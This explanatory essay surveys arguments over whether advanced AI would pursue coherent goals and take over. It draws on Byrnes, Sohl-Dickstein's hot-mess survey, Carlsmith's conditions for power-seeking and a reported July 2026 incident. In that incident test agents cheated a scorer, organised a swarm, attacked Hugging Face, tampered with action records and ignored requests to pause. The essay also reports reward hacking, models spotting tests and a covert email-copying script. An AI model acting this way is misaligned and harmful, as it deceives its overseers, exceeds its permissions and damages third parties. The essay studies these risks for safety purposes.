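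Byrnes argues that consequentialist programs are ruthless by default because they are built to find whatever scores highest. If the objective is a person's happiness, the program searches for the action most likely to produce it, which may be drugging the person by force. Similarly, a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught lying. Byrnes says that anyone who worked with such programs before language models became dominant will recognize the pattern. He doesn't mind ruthlessness in a program that plays chess or designs chips. He accepts that programmers might learn to build consequentialist AIs that are not ruthless, but he thinks nobody yet knows how.

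Imitation avoids the problem, since most of the people the AI copies are not ruthless. But Byrnes argues that imitation cannot lead to superintelligence. Human brains have much the same design as they had in Pleistocene Africa, and since then people have invented language, science and industry without examples to copy. AIs that could do the same would have a huge market. By his arithmetic, a hundred AIs with the abilities of Jeff Bezos, who earned about $250 billion, could in principle earn $25 trillion over twenty years. Developers will therefore either invent a new kind of AI or find a way to make language models consequentialist. Byrnes expects the first but predicts the same ruthlessness either way.

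### Why he discounts today's language models

Byrnes thinks we can infer very little about superintelligence from language models, even though they are the most humanlike AIs anyone has built and most of them are polite. In his view, their abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text, so their good behaviour is a product of imitation. Expecting a very different AI to behave the same way because both are "AI" would be like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

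A commenter objected that developers now rely increasingly on reinforcement learning after pretraining, which should make Byrnes less sure where the models' abilities come from. Another commenter asked whether he would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate training and the models were still not psychopathic. Byrnes told this reader that the amount of computing power spent on reinforcement learning is not what matters. He would look at whether it had diluted the effects of pretraining until they hardly counted. He then described results that would puzzle him:

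- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from scratch by reinforcement learning alone, and got one that was not psychopathic.
- He would probably be confused if heavy reinforcement learning turned a model's written reasoning into gibberish in no known language and the model still was not psychopathic.
- He would maybe be confused if models began producing results that their pretrained versions would essentially never reach, even with clever sampling.

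He added that confusion would not necessarily change his mind. Still, the list is useful, because he discounts evidence from every existing AI, which would otherwise make his theory very hard to refute. The list also shows that the behaviour of ordinary chatbots could do little to settle the matter for him.

The longest exchange in the comments was about learning over long periods. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have invented anything comparable to human science. He thinks today's kind of model could not do it. To succeed, the AIs would have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would pile up, so they would need some test of what works. Byrnes says such a test amounts to an objective. Over the centuries, learning from that test would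 replace what the models had absorbed from human text, including their kindness.

One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep such AIs nice by continuing character training, which teaches a model to act as a particular kind of person, while the AI learned. The commenter noted that people also learn for decades and often interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which strengthens those values. Byrnes answered that character training works because a model that has described itself as honest tends to continue the text as an honest person would. If people everywhere lied immediately after promising to be honest, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model drifts from human text, the less reason there is to expect character training to work.

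This is a good reply if the drift is as large as Byrnes supposes. But he also thinks language models cannot learn this way, so he and the commenter were arguing about a machine whose workings neither could describe in detail.

Other readers asked how Byrnes knew that imitation and consequentialism were the only possibilities. He conceded that ordinary programming can also achieve impressive things but doubted that it could lead to superintelligence, and said he would expect to have heard of any other promising approach. One reader suggested having a model think for a long time and training it on the best of what it wrote. Byrnes thought that errors would creep in and each round of training would build on them.

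Another commenter accepted that a superintelligence would be consequentialist but questioned whether it would be ruthless. A planning program scores its internal picture of the world rather than the world itself, and that score could depend on learned ideas such as obedience or keeping promises. The commenter acknowledged that a long search may find plans that score highly for obedience without being obedient. But such a program would also find plans that only looked profitable, and it would fail at business until its developers made it more cautious about errors in its picture of the world. The methods that fixed this might also help with plans that only looked obedient. Nobody has shown that they would, but the suggestion weakens Byrnes's argument that consequentialism leads to ruthlessness, and it doesn't rely on imitation.

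### The human counterexample

People are a problem for this case because they are intelligent enough to have built a civilization, yet they forget their plans, break their resolutions and want incompatible things. Mowshowitz replies that an agent's psychological complexity is its best way of coping with its limitations, so it should disappear as the limitations do. He says this happens when people become sufficiently advanced in one area.

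Human expertise gives Mowshowitz some support. A chess grandmaster who can't stick to a diet still won't give away a rook on a whim. But the rules of chess set the player's goal, and mastering the game doesn't make the rest of the player's life serve a single purpose. An AI could likewise be excellent in a thousand areas and still have no consistent way of trading one against another. Mowshowitz could answer that dividing effort between areas is also a skill, which a more capable AI would have more of. That is plausible for time and money, where waste is easy to see. It is less clear that practice would settle how much an agent should care about two very different things, because no result would show that it had chosen wrongly.

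Even if the complexity disappeared, the remaining goal might not resemble a villain's. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay expects companies to create a superhuman researcher mainly by rewarding it for research, and thinks its main drive would be to do research now, with any longer-term aims secondary. Such an AI could be coherent and still be badly suited to a long conspiracy, because a patient plan would keep interrupting its research. The commenter meant this as bad news, in reply to someone who expected a very capable AI to see the danger of building even smarter ones and pause.

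Mowshowitz doesn't think an AI must be consequentialist to be dangerous. He thinks an AI that followed an ideal of virtue or a set of rules would also conclude that it should gain power, and that power is especially useful to an agent that hasn't yet decided what it ultimately wants. He makes an exception for goals that directly conflict with having power. That exception could matter a great deal, since a rule against taking control from people is the kind of rule a developer would try to instil.

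Human kindness challenges Byrnes's prediction more directly than human inconsistency does. People are consequentialist enough to build companies and sciences, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and gives the example of a retired hospice nurse alone with her dying daughter during a blizzard. Nobody will ever find out what she does, but he expects more than 90% of people in her place to comfort the daughter. He thinks evolution gave humans social instincts that make them care about others for their own sake. This suggests to him that a safe design for AI probably exists too, though it might depend on growing up in a human body among other people, which developers can't easily arrange.

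One reader thought that developers could use selection to produce AIs that are good allies. People who seemed to be good allies did better, the reader argued, and becoming one was easier than faking it. Developers can also watch an AI far more closely than people can watch each other. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently clever person who cared only about having many grandchildren could copy any behaviour that helped, including kindness, and would do at least as well as someone with ordinary feelings. He thinks pretending is emotionally tiring for most people but not mentally difficult. He also thinks that evolution had no way to build such a ruthless drive into human brains, and that humans, described in a line he quotes as "the least intelligent species capable of building an industrial civilization", are too poor at long-term planning to make good use of one.

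That last reply is also the best available answer to the objection that humans are inconsistent. If people are inconsistent because they are only just intelligent enough for what they do, smarter minds should be more consistent than people are. By the same reasoning, more capable people should tend to undermine themselves less than other people do, and so should more capable AI systems when compared with others of their kind.

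## The case that smarter systems are less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory, from his 2023 essay, predicts that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He thought the standard story implicitly assumes that a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or human institution. Some readers objected that they had never assumed this, including one who was planning for AIs about as messy as people, at least at first.

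Sohl-Dickstein's first reason for doubt was that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change. He saw no clear sign that clever people sabotage themselves less than others do. Another reason was that when a language model did something unexpected, its behavior was almost always badly thought out rather than aimed at some other clear goal. A slightly different wording of the request could produce different behavior.

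He also argued that serving a single goal is a very strong constraint on behaviour, and that it becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. An AI with ten habits has 45 pairs that might conflict, while one with a thousand has 499,500. Hägele and colleagues later went further, writing that the number of constraints needed to keep a system moving steadily toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary. They also wrote that only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems optimize one fixed objective.

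In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM let Anthropic's model Claude write the rebuttal. Systems that produce grammatical English are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, yet language models produce it all the time, because training doesn't pick systems at random. This defeats the argument that coherent systems are unlikely because they are rare among possible systems. However, training teaches grammar because nearly every sentence in the training text rewards it. It would produce lasting devotion to one goal only if something in the training rewarded that too.

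Sohl-Dickstein saw one advantage in failures that resemble industrial accidents. A supercoherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, and then turn on people without warning. An incoherent AI would be obviously incoherent at every stage of development.

That is less comforting if the failures are rare. Suppose an AI that runs a power station loses track of its job once in 10,000 shifts. Engineers who tested it for 100 shifts would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If 1,000 power stations then used it for three shifts a day, it would fail about twice a week. The warning would come from accidents at working power stations. One reader also pointed out that a clever, supercoherent AI could pretend to be muddled.

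### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory by asking fourteen acquaintances for their opinions, because there was no accepted way to compare the coherence of things as different as a crow and a corporation. All fourteen had a PhD or were working toward one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

Four people drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One of the five had also written the list of organisms.

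For intelligence, raters were told to judge capability and ignore how effectively the entity uses it. For coherence, raters answered the three-part question described earlier, which included how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function" and how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

To avoid influencing the result, Sohl-Dickstein kept his hypothesis from the raters, shuffled the list for each of them, and asked each about only one of the two qualities. He had also agreed in advance to analyse fictional characters separately, since their traits might not go together as they do in real life. The raters also disagreed about these characters, with some ranking them among the humans and others giving them the lowest possible intelligence.

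Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and found the pattern he had predicted. Among living creatures, humans, organizations and machine-learning models alike, the entities that one group of raters thought more intelligent were thought less coherent by the other group. At the same judged intelligence, though, the models seemed far less coherent than living creatures. He suggested that evolution may preserve extra intelligence only in creatures that use it to survive and reproduce. He warned against reading much into comparisons between categories, because at least one rater had ranked every organization above every individual human on the grounds that organizations are made of humans.

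The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings for coherence differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the overall trend was still larger than the error bars, though error bars only show how precisely a survey has measured an average. If some raters were judging whether an entity wants one simple thing and others were judging whether it gets in its own way, their average doesn't measure either. Sohl-Dickstein said the disagreement should make people suspicious of what the question had measured, and he called the survey a pilot with suggestive rather than definitive results.

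Hägele and colleagues reported the survey again in 2026, beside their experiments on the errors of AI models. RobertM called this "unserious".

### What the raters may have judged

Sohl-Dickstein himself raised one of the strongest objections, that people may mistake an intelligent creature's good plans for incoherence because its goals are harder to work out. A crow that drops a walnut on a road and flies off seems to have lost interest, unless the observer knows it is waiting for a car to crack the shell. He allowed that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

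Several LessWrong readers suspected that the raters had judged how easy each entity is to describe. One imagined putting an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when thirsty, so it isn't pursuing water very well, but it still feels coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does. Another noted that a ball rolling down a hill is easy to describe as minimizing its potential energy. If the raters were judging simplicity, the survey is weak evidence about takeover, because a dangerous AI doesn't need to be simple. Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which wants paperclips, staples and giant clocks, would be hard to describe, but its preferences would still be perfectly coherent.

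Another possibility is that raters expect more of intelligent things, and each ability an entity gains gives it a new way to be visibly inconsistent. A person who leaves the window open with the heating on looks scatterbrained. A thermostat that does the heating in the same room wastes just as much energy, but nobody thinks worse of it, since it can't close the window.

The list of organizations had a selection problem that Sohl-Dickstein didn't discuss. People asked to name organizations will think of prominent ones, and organizations become prominent by being clever, well coordinated, or both. In a group with 100 organizations of each type (clever and coherent, clever and muddled, dull and coherent, dull and muddled), cleverness and coherence are unrelated. But if the dull and muddled ones never become well known, half of the clever organizations on the list will be coherent, and so will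 all of the dull ones. A survey would then find that clever organizations are less coherent, purely because of which ones got onto the list. The reader who raised this objection didn't think it explained the results for animals and plants.

Despite these objections, the raters may still have been judging something real. A commenter on RobertM's post thought they were judging how well an entity's parts work together compared with how well they could. He agreed that Google is less coherent in this sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it is far more capable now. But he thought it would be a serious mistake to find this reassuring.

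Sohl-Dickstein hoped that others would replace his raters' opinions with measurements. He suggested testing whether small changes to a machine-learning model's task change its performance. Researchers could also estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as food or time, an animal uses on things that don't help it survive or reproduce. But he acknowledged that it would be hard to decide, for example, whether play counts as waste.

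### Amoebas and bleach

Branwen, who wrote the Clippy story, answered the essay with a parody in the LessWrong comments. In it, an amoeba worries that humans might wipe out amoebas to keep their food factories clean. The amoeba surveys microbes, humans and human organizations, finds that the smarter ones are less coherent, and concludes that humans are unlikely to be a threat, even though people kill amoebas by pouring bleach down the drain.

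Branwen argued that the essay relies on an unstated premise, that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, which is plainly false. He noted that the raters had put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet it still passes laws that bind both him and Sohl-Dickstein. He allowed that incoherence might make a powerful agent somewhat less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. But relying on that would require knowing whether incoherence grows fast enough to cancel out the growth in power, which nobody has a way to measure.

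Sohl-Dickstein expects incoherent AI to cause accidents, so the parody doesn't refute him by showing that such AI could do harm. But it is relevant to his conclusion that people should worry less about AI as an existential risk. People who pour bleach down a drain kill amoebas without having any plan for them. People have also driven many species extinct by hunting them and clearing their land, mostly without intending to. A reader of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* made a similar point about trees, which never sabotage themselves but whose fate is in human hands.

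Another LessWrong commenter proposed asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. Humans are incoherent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never appear by accident. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this with his rule that effectiveness depends on capability as well as coherence.

He also thought the trend might reverse. Sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form organizations with a mission. He therefore suggested watching for signs that coherence has begun to rise with intelligence, and treating them as a warning.

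Some critics expect the trend to reverse above the human level, with smarter systems becoming more coherent. If so, no survey of crows, companies and early language models could detect the reversal. One reader who held this view admitted disliking it because it meant no experiment possible today could settle the question.

### How much goal-pursuit people will pay for

Grace doubts the coherent villain for a different reason. She argues that very useful systems might stay far from the maximizer end of her spectrum, not that systems become messier as they become smarter. She calls systems that are even less like maximizers than people are "weak pseudo-agents", and the household robot made of reflexes is one.

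Grace accepts that customers will want some goal-directedness, because without it a person has to decide on the steps and ask the AI for each one. But if a near-maximizer is so hard to direct that a slightly wrong goal could cause a catastrophe, smaller versions of the problem should annoy its users long before that. She notes that employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects buyers to favour AIs that achieve much of what they want without side effects bad enough to put them off. Those AIs would probably still have more agency than is good for society, because some of their side effects would harm other people.

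If Grace is right, an AI whose job is to make Walmart profitable would forecast sales and plan strategy, as a person with that job would, rather than invent nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains.

Grace also doubts that an incoherent system would reliably fix itself, because it would make the repairs with the same muddled thinking that needs repair. Suppose the entity in her example, whose preferences about fruit are circular, notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now rates bananas, oranges and pears the same, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it is as incoherent as before. She guesses that most repairs would work better than this one.

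Her critics reply that buyers' demands will grow. If one political party uses an AI that places advertisements very effectively, the other party will need an AI that can win against it, which is harder than winning an ordinary election. Eventually people will ask for things that all of humanity couldn't do together, and any system that reliably does them must find methods that nobody has thought of. Some of those methods will involve gathering resources or manipulating people.

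This is a good reason to expect dangerous shortcuts on hard tasks, but a weaker reason to expect a lasting goal. An AI could find a cure for cancer by a strange and harmful method and then have no further goal.

### The paint factory

The blogger nostalgebraist questioned the assumption that the villain would have a fixed goal. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes the usual picture, in which an AI has many abilities, such as working out what people are thinking, and each serves a smaller goal. A final goal surrounds them, controls everything else, and can't be changed by anything inside. He asked why anyone should expect an AI to be built this way. A follow-up post, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022), calls such AIs wrapper-minds.

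A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum built on this to argue that training and use will eliminate "fanatical" maximizers. In the writer's example, an AI that makes red paint tries new methods at random. It cuts off a security guard's arm and finds that this produces a lot of red liquid, and its owners delete it. An AI that causes small, hidden harms may do well, but one that kills openly will not survive unless it can kill everyone who might delete it. The writer calls the gap between small harms and total victory "deletion valley", and a process that improves an AI by trial and error is unlikely to cross it.

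In one thought experiment, Fred is a fanatical maximizer and Charlie is an AI with changeable goals. Their owner asks each for the most appealing colour for a shop front. Charlie recommends light green after a few days, while Fred spends a year finding a shade that is 2% better. Later, the owners of a paint factory decide to switch from red to blue and upgrade their AI to match. If Fred wants only red paint, he must rebel at once, however poor his odds, because the upgrade will erase his goal. Charlie accepts the upgrade and gets a faster computer. Owners therefore keep AIs like Charlie, and AIs like Fred die out.

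The argument depends on the assumptions that AI improves fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard. The writer also accepts that owners might reward the wrong behaviour. A dictator could train an AI on ever larger wars, or a company could ignore its AI hacking competitors.

Even with careful owners, the safety of the surviving AIs depends largely on why they behave well. The writer thinks an AI is more likely to learn "don't kill more than a few people" than the same rule with an exception for killing all eight billion. That is plausible if the AI has learned a habit, as Grace's weak pseudo-agents would. But an AI that plans, as Byrnes expects, might avoid killing only because its owners would delete it. It could work out the exception for itself, since killing everyone would leave nobody to delete it. Owners who saw only good behaviour would have trouble telling which sort of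 AI they had.

*The bullseye framework*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a related case that even a very capable AI would be bad at conquest. Training removes the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its job and leaves the others. Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories and was still a world chess champion, because the theories didn't affect his chess. Similarly, an AI could be superb at its work and hopeless at taking over the planet, because nobody had trained it to do that. But companies have good reasons to train AIs in strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and the control of machines. An AI with that training would have practised most of the skills needed for a takeover without ever having attempted one.

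## The case that an AI with messy motives could still take over

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei agrees that real AI systems are psychologically messy, but he still thinks one could take over. He rejects the view that an AI would never seize power because companies train it to do what people ask, just as nobody worries that a Roomba will turn murderous. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably produce power-seeking. People who hold that view argue that if gaining power helps with writing an app, proving a theorem and designing a drug, an AI that practises all three will learn that power is useful in general and seek it in the world.

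Amodei thinks the behaviour of existing models already refutes the view that there is no danger, since companies have seen obsession, flattery, deception and blackmail in them. He thinks people who see disaster as inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He worries that some of a model's unintended habits will be both persistent and destructive.

Amodei gives no numbers, but suppose training leaves 1,000 odd habits in a model, one in 50 is coherent and lasting, and one in 20 of those is dangerous. The model then has one dangerous habit, and so does every copy of it. Amodei also doubts that well-behaved AIs would keep the bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways, so the models may fail in similar ways.

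His examples are deliberately strange. An AI that has read many stories about rebellious machines might come to expect that it will rebel too. It might decide that humanity deserves to be exterminated for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and wins by eliminating every other player. It might develop a personality that people would call paranoid or violent in a human. Or it might enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind, regardless of what its scheme was supposed to achieve.

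People with strange beliefs can still work carefully. In a later part of the essay, about people who might misuse AI, Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither came close to taking over a country, but they had only human abilities, and Amodei is worried about similar motives in something far more capable.

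An experiment at Anthropic offers some support for this case. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways too, though nobody had given it a destructive goal. It did so because of a conclusion about its own character, much as HQU did in Branwen's story after reading about Clippy.

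Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand the training tasks. Claude then continued to think of itself as good. A trap like this can be easy to remove once found, but Amodei thinks there are probably a vast number of others, and testing may not reveal them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's pre-release checks. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it wasn't being tested.

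### How long a bid for power needs coherence

Amodei doesn't say how long a dangerous habit would have to last. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more precise about what an AI needs before it will seek power the way takeover stories describe. He lists four conditions on its agency, meaning how it turns aims into actions, and two on its motives. He uses the word "coherence" for only one of them, but it is possible to work out how much coherence each one requires.

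| Condition | What it requires | Coherence needed, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | The AI can search through plans, choose one by some criteria and carry it out | Enough preference coherence to rank the plans, while it is choosing |
| Planning-driven behaviour | In this case a plan drives what the AI does | None outside this one case |
| Adequate execution coherence | The AI carries out its plan instead of dropping it for other priorities | Goal stability, from the decision until the AI has the power |
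| Consideration of rogue options | One of the plans it considers involves seizing power | None, since the idea only has to come up once |
| Consequentialism | Some part of its motivation is about causing results in the world | None between its motives, since one part is enough |
| Adequate time horizon | It cares about results far enough ahead to gain power and then use it | None by itself, since an AI can care about the far future today and forget it tomorrow |

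An AI could meet five of these conditions and still be incoherent most of the time. Execution is the difficult one, and how long it takes depends on the plan. As an example of too little time, Carlsmith describes an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Stealing extra computing power might help the AI, but it couldn't do so before the deadline.

Speed would help an AI with messy motives mainly by giving people less time to notice its plan. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a plan that would take a person 100 days of thinking might take the AI one to ten. But the plan would have just as many steps, and the AI would have just as many chances to lose track of it.

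Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions, and that developers are working towards the rest. An assistant has to stick to a plan to run a week-long coding project. He sees less commercial demand for AIs that care about the very distant future, though a customer might ask for help growing a company over five years. An AI might also come to care about the distant future by accident, for example by interpreting "harmlessness" to include preventing harm centuries from now.

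Even an AI that met all six conditions would seek power only if that seemed better than its alternatives. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would have to lie, break the law and live on the run, and who has a 50% chance of success. Suppose keeping her job is worth 10 points, the money 40, failure −30, and the lying and stealing −10 whether or not she succeeds. Theft is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 − 10 = −5, which is less than her job is worth, so she stays. If she becomes a much better hacker and her chance rises to 95%, theft is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 30 − 10 = 26.5, so she steals the money, though her wants haven't changed.

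An AI's good conduct could disappear as it grew more capable, even if its motives stayed the same. Carlsmith considers the extreme case of an AI that could easily take over by many different routes. It would have little reason to fear failure, and if it disliked lying, it could probably find a route that required little of it. A slight preference for having power might then be enough to make it take over. He thinks people may well be able to avoid creating an AI in that position. They can influence an AI's options as well as its motives, much as societies prevent crime both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

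### When capability makes up for muddle

Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb, that an AI's effectiveness is its capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, gives another reason to worry about muddled systems. An AI with capability 100 that applies a fifth of it coherently (100 × 0.2 = 20) is four times as effective as one with capability 10 that applies half (10 × 0.5 = 5).

The two systems would be equally effective only if the stronger one's coherent fraction fell to 5%, and, as Branwen pointed out, nobody can measure whether coherence falls that fast.

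The rule works best where wasted effort does no harm. A factory that scraps most of what it makes can still outsell a smaller, more efficient rival. In a secret plan, though, a lapse can ruin everything done so far. If a plan has 100 steps and the AI has a 99% chance of staying on track at each one, it will finish about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish about 0.6% of the time.

Running many copies makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. If 1,000 copies each try the 100-step plan with a 95% chance of success at each step, about six will finish. But the other 994 will stray from the plan, and any of them might give it away. A muddled AI is therefore most dangerous when failed attempts do it little harm, as is often the case in hacking, or when copies can continue from where others stopped.

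### Models that want high scores

In November 2026 Christiano, whose 2019 essay described AI systems pursuing measured targets, gave three public lectures in Toronto known as the Hinton Lectures. He helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. He began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems with goals would be in charge of Earth, as people are now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

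When the podcast 80,000 Hours published the lectures, it summarized Christiano's argument that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. If a model can cheat in ten ways and its graders can detect eight, the penalties will discourage those eight and leave the model relying on the other two. He doesn't think any of the available fixes is reliable yet.

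A model that wants a high score on its current task has little reason to take over the world. The task will be over in hours or days, so power that arrives later is useless to it. It therefore fails Carlsmith's condition about time horizons. This changes if the model wants high scores in general, or if models help one another get them in a shared project that outlasts any single task. Christiano warns that an out-of-control swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government, and might succeed, as early as 2027.

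Future swarms may be much larger and more capable. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's claim in the second lecture that, if recent progress is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and relentlessly pursue their goals. Relentless pursuit would require quite stable goals, and his main evidence that a swarm might have them is an incident from July 2026.

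### The Hugging Face swarm

OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access, but some of them set up a message board and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI was running with fewer safeguards than its public products.

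Investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, though many may never have found the board.

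The agents on the board were mostly stuck. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, even when their tasks looked impossible.

Many of the agents had already worked out their flags by cheating. But they had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags as intended, so they set out to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking up solutions. Both concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and neither found that they wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake.

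The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so this work didn't improve their scores. Hundreds of agents kept up an ambitious project for days because of a false belief. This is close to what Amodei described in January, an odd idea that becomes coherent and persistent, though the agents' idea was about an exam, not about exterminating humanity.

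The agents also kept working on the project after they lost interest in their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help the others. One agent became the main organizer and handed out hundreds of assignments, which the investigators estimated were about a tenth of all those on the board. It appointed "recruiters" to find agents with little of their budget left and talk them into taking risks. An agent that had lost sight of its original task wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

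These agents stopped following their instructions, which would usually count as a failure of goal stability. But they drifted toward the group's goal, and the message board showed that goal to each new agent. The copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* relied on a shared memory bank in much the same way. So a swarm can pursue one aim for longer than its members could alone, which weakens the argument that forgetful AIs would be bad at conspiring.

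The agents in the swarm still did not act as one. OpenAI describes one agent whose programs blocked the others' work and which ignored their requests to pause. An agent that doubted whether it had permission to attack Hugging Face held back at first, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part or argued against particular tactics, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

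Few of the agents already on the board seem to have refused to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before it began soon joined in. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". This figure is weak evidence about AI agents in general, because it covers only those that had already chosen to stay on a board full of plans for cheating.

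Another weakness in the evidence is that a model involved in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the analysis. The investigators relied on it because they had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

### A failed takeover or a car without brakes

Christiano thinks the attack went almost the way a takeover attempt would. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of his lectures, it mainly lacked an ambition to take over completely and agents that saw humans as obstacles. The METR and Redwood report supports him on what was missing. Many agents wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the agents in the investigators' sample did so on a small scale. But wherever the investigators found agents explaining why, the purpose was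 to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The remaining steps may be short. An agent that wants to control its score has a reason to care about the people who can change the scorer or switch it off. The agent only has to notice this, which fits Carlsmith's condition that the idea of seizing power must come up. But the swarm would need a reason to continue after people stopped the test, and nothing in the July incident shows that the agents cared about anything beyond that point.

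The scale of the cooperation surprised Cotra, one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, or one agent that had created helpers. She also wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Amodei's worry has also changed. In a September essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like this could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

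Christiano's own odds of takeover are high, but he doesn't regard it as inevitable. He estimates a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his much lower estimate for an actual takeover. If both estimates rest on the same assumptions, he thinks an AI with that much power would probably not use it to take over, at least in the first year.

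The economist Daron Acemoglu interprets the incident differently. In an article for Social Europe, he argues that companies train models to score well on narrow and imperfect measures, such as user approval, task completion and test results, which leads to "distorted intelligence". Each new round of training adds an ability and may damage the model's behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. Acemoglu suggests that the agents may just be like a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work, rather than the supercar many people see, which wants to take the wheel from its driver.

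Acemoglu and Christiano largely agree in blaming training that rewards high scores, but they disagree about what more capability would do. Christiano expects more capable models to pursue high scores by more ambitious means. Acemoglu expects a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more of it, and he sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control.

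A more recent incident fits Acemoglu's picture well. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* describes an agent that, after a context reset, wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI, which disclosed the episode on 18 November, suspected it was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions but wasn't sure.

The July swarm is harder to describe as brittle. A faulty car usually stops when it hits something, but these agents tried new approaches when old ones failed. Although they made mistakes and wasted an enormous amount of work, they divided up the labour and got further than they could have alone.

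Acemoglu's remedies also fit the incident poorly. He wants simpler measures that are harder to cheat, and models that stick to one clearly defined kind of work, such as law. ExploitGym was already a narrow test, and the agents had cheated its simplest measure, whether an agent had the right flag. Keeping a model to one domain would also help less if that domain were hacking than if it were contract law.

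His argument about monitoring is stronger. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. A hundredfold reduction would have made a great difference in July, but it would offer less protection in the world of billions of AIs that Christiano expects. If one agent in 20 would otherwise misbehave, one in 2,000 still would, which is 500,000 out of every billion. Those agents would be far more dangerous if they could find one another, as the July agents did.

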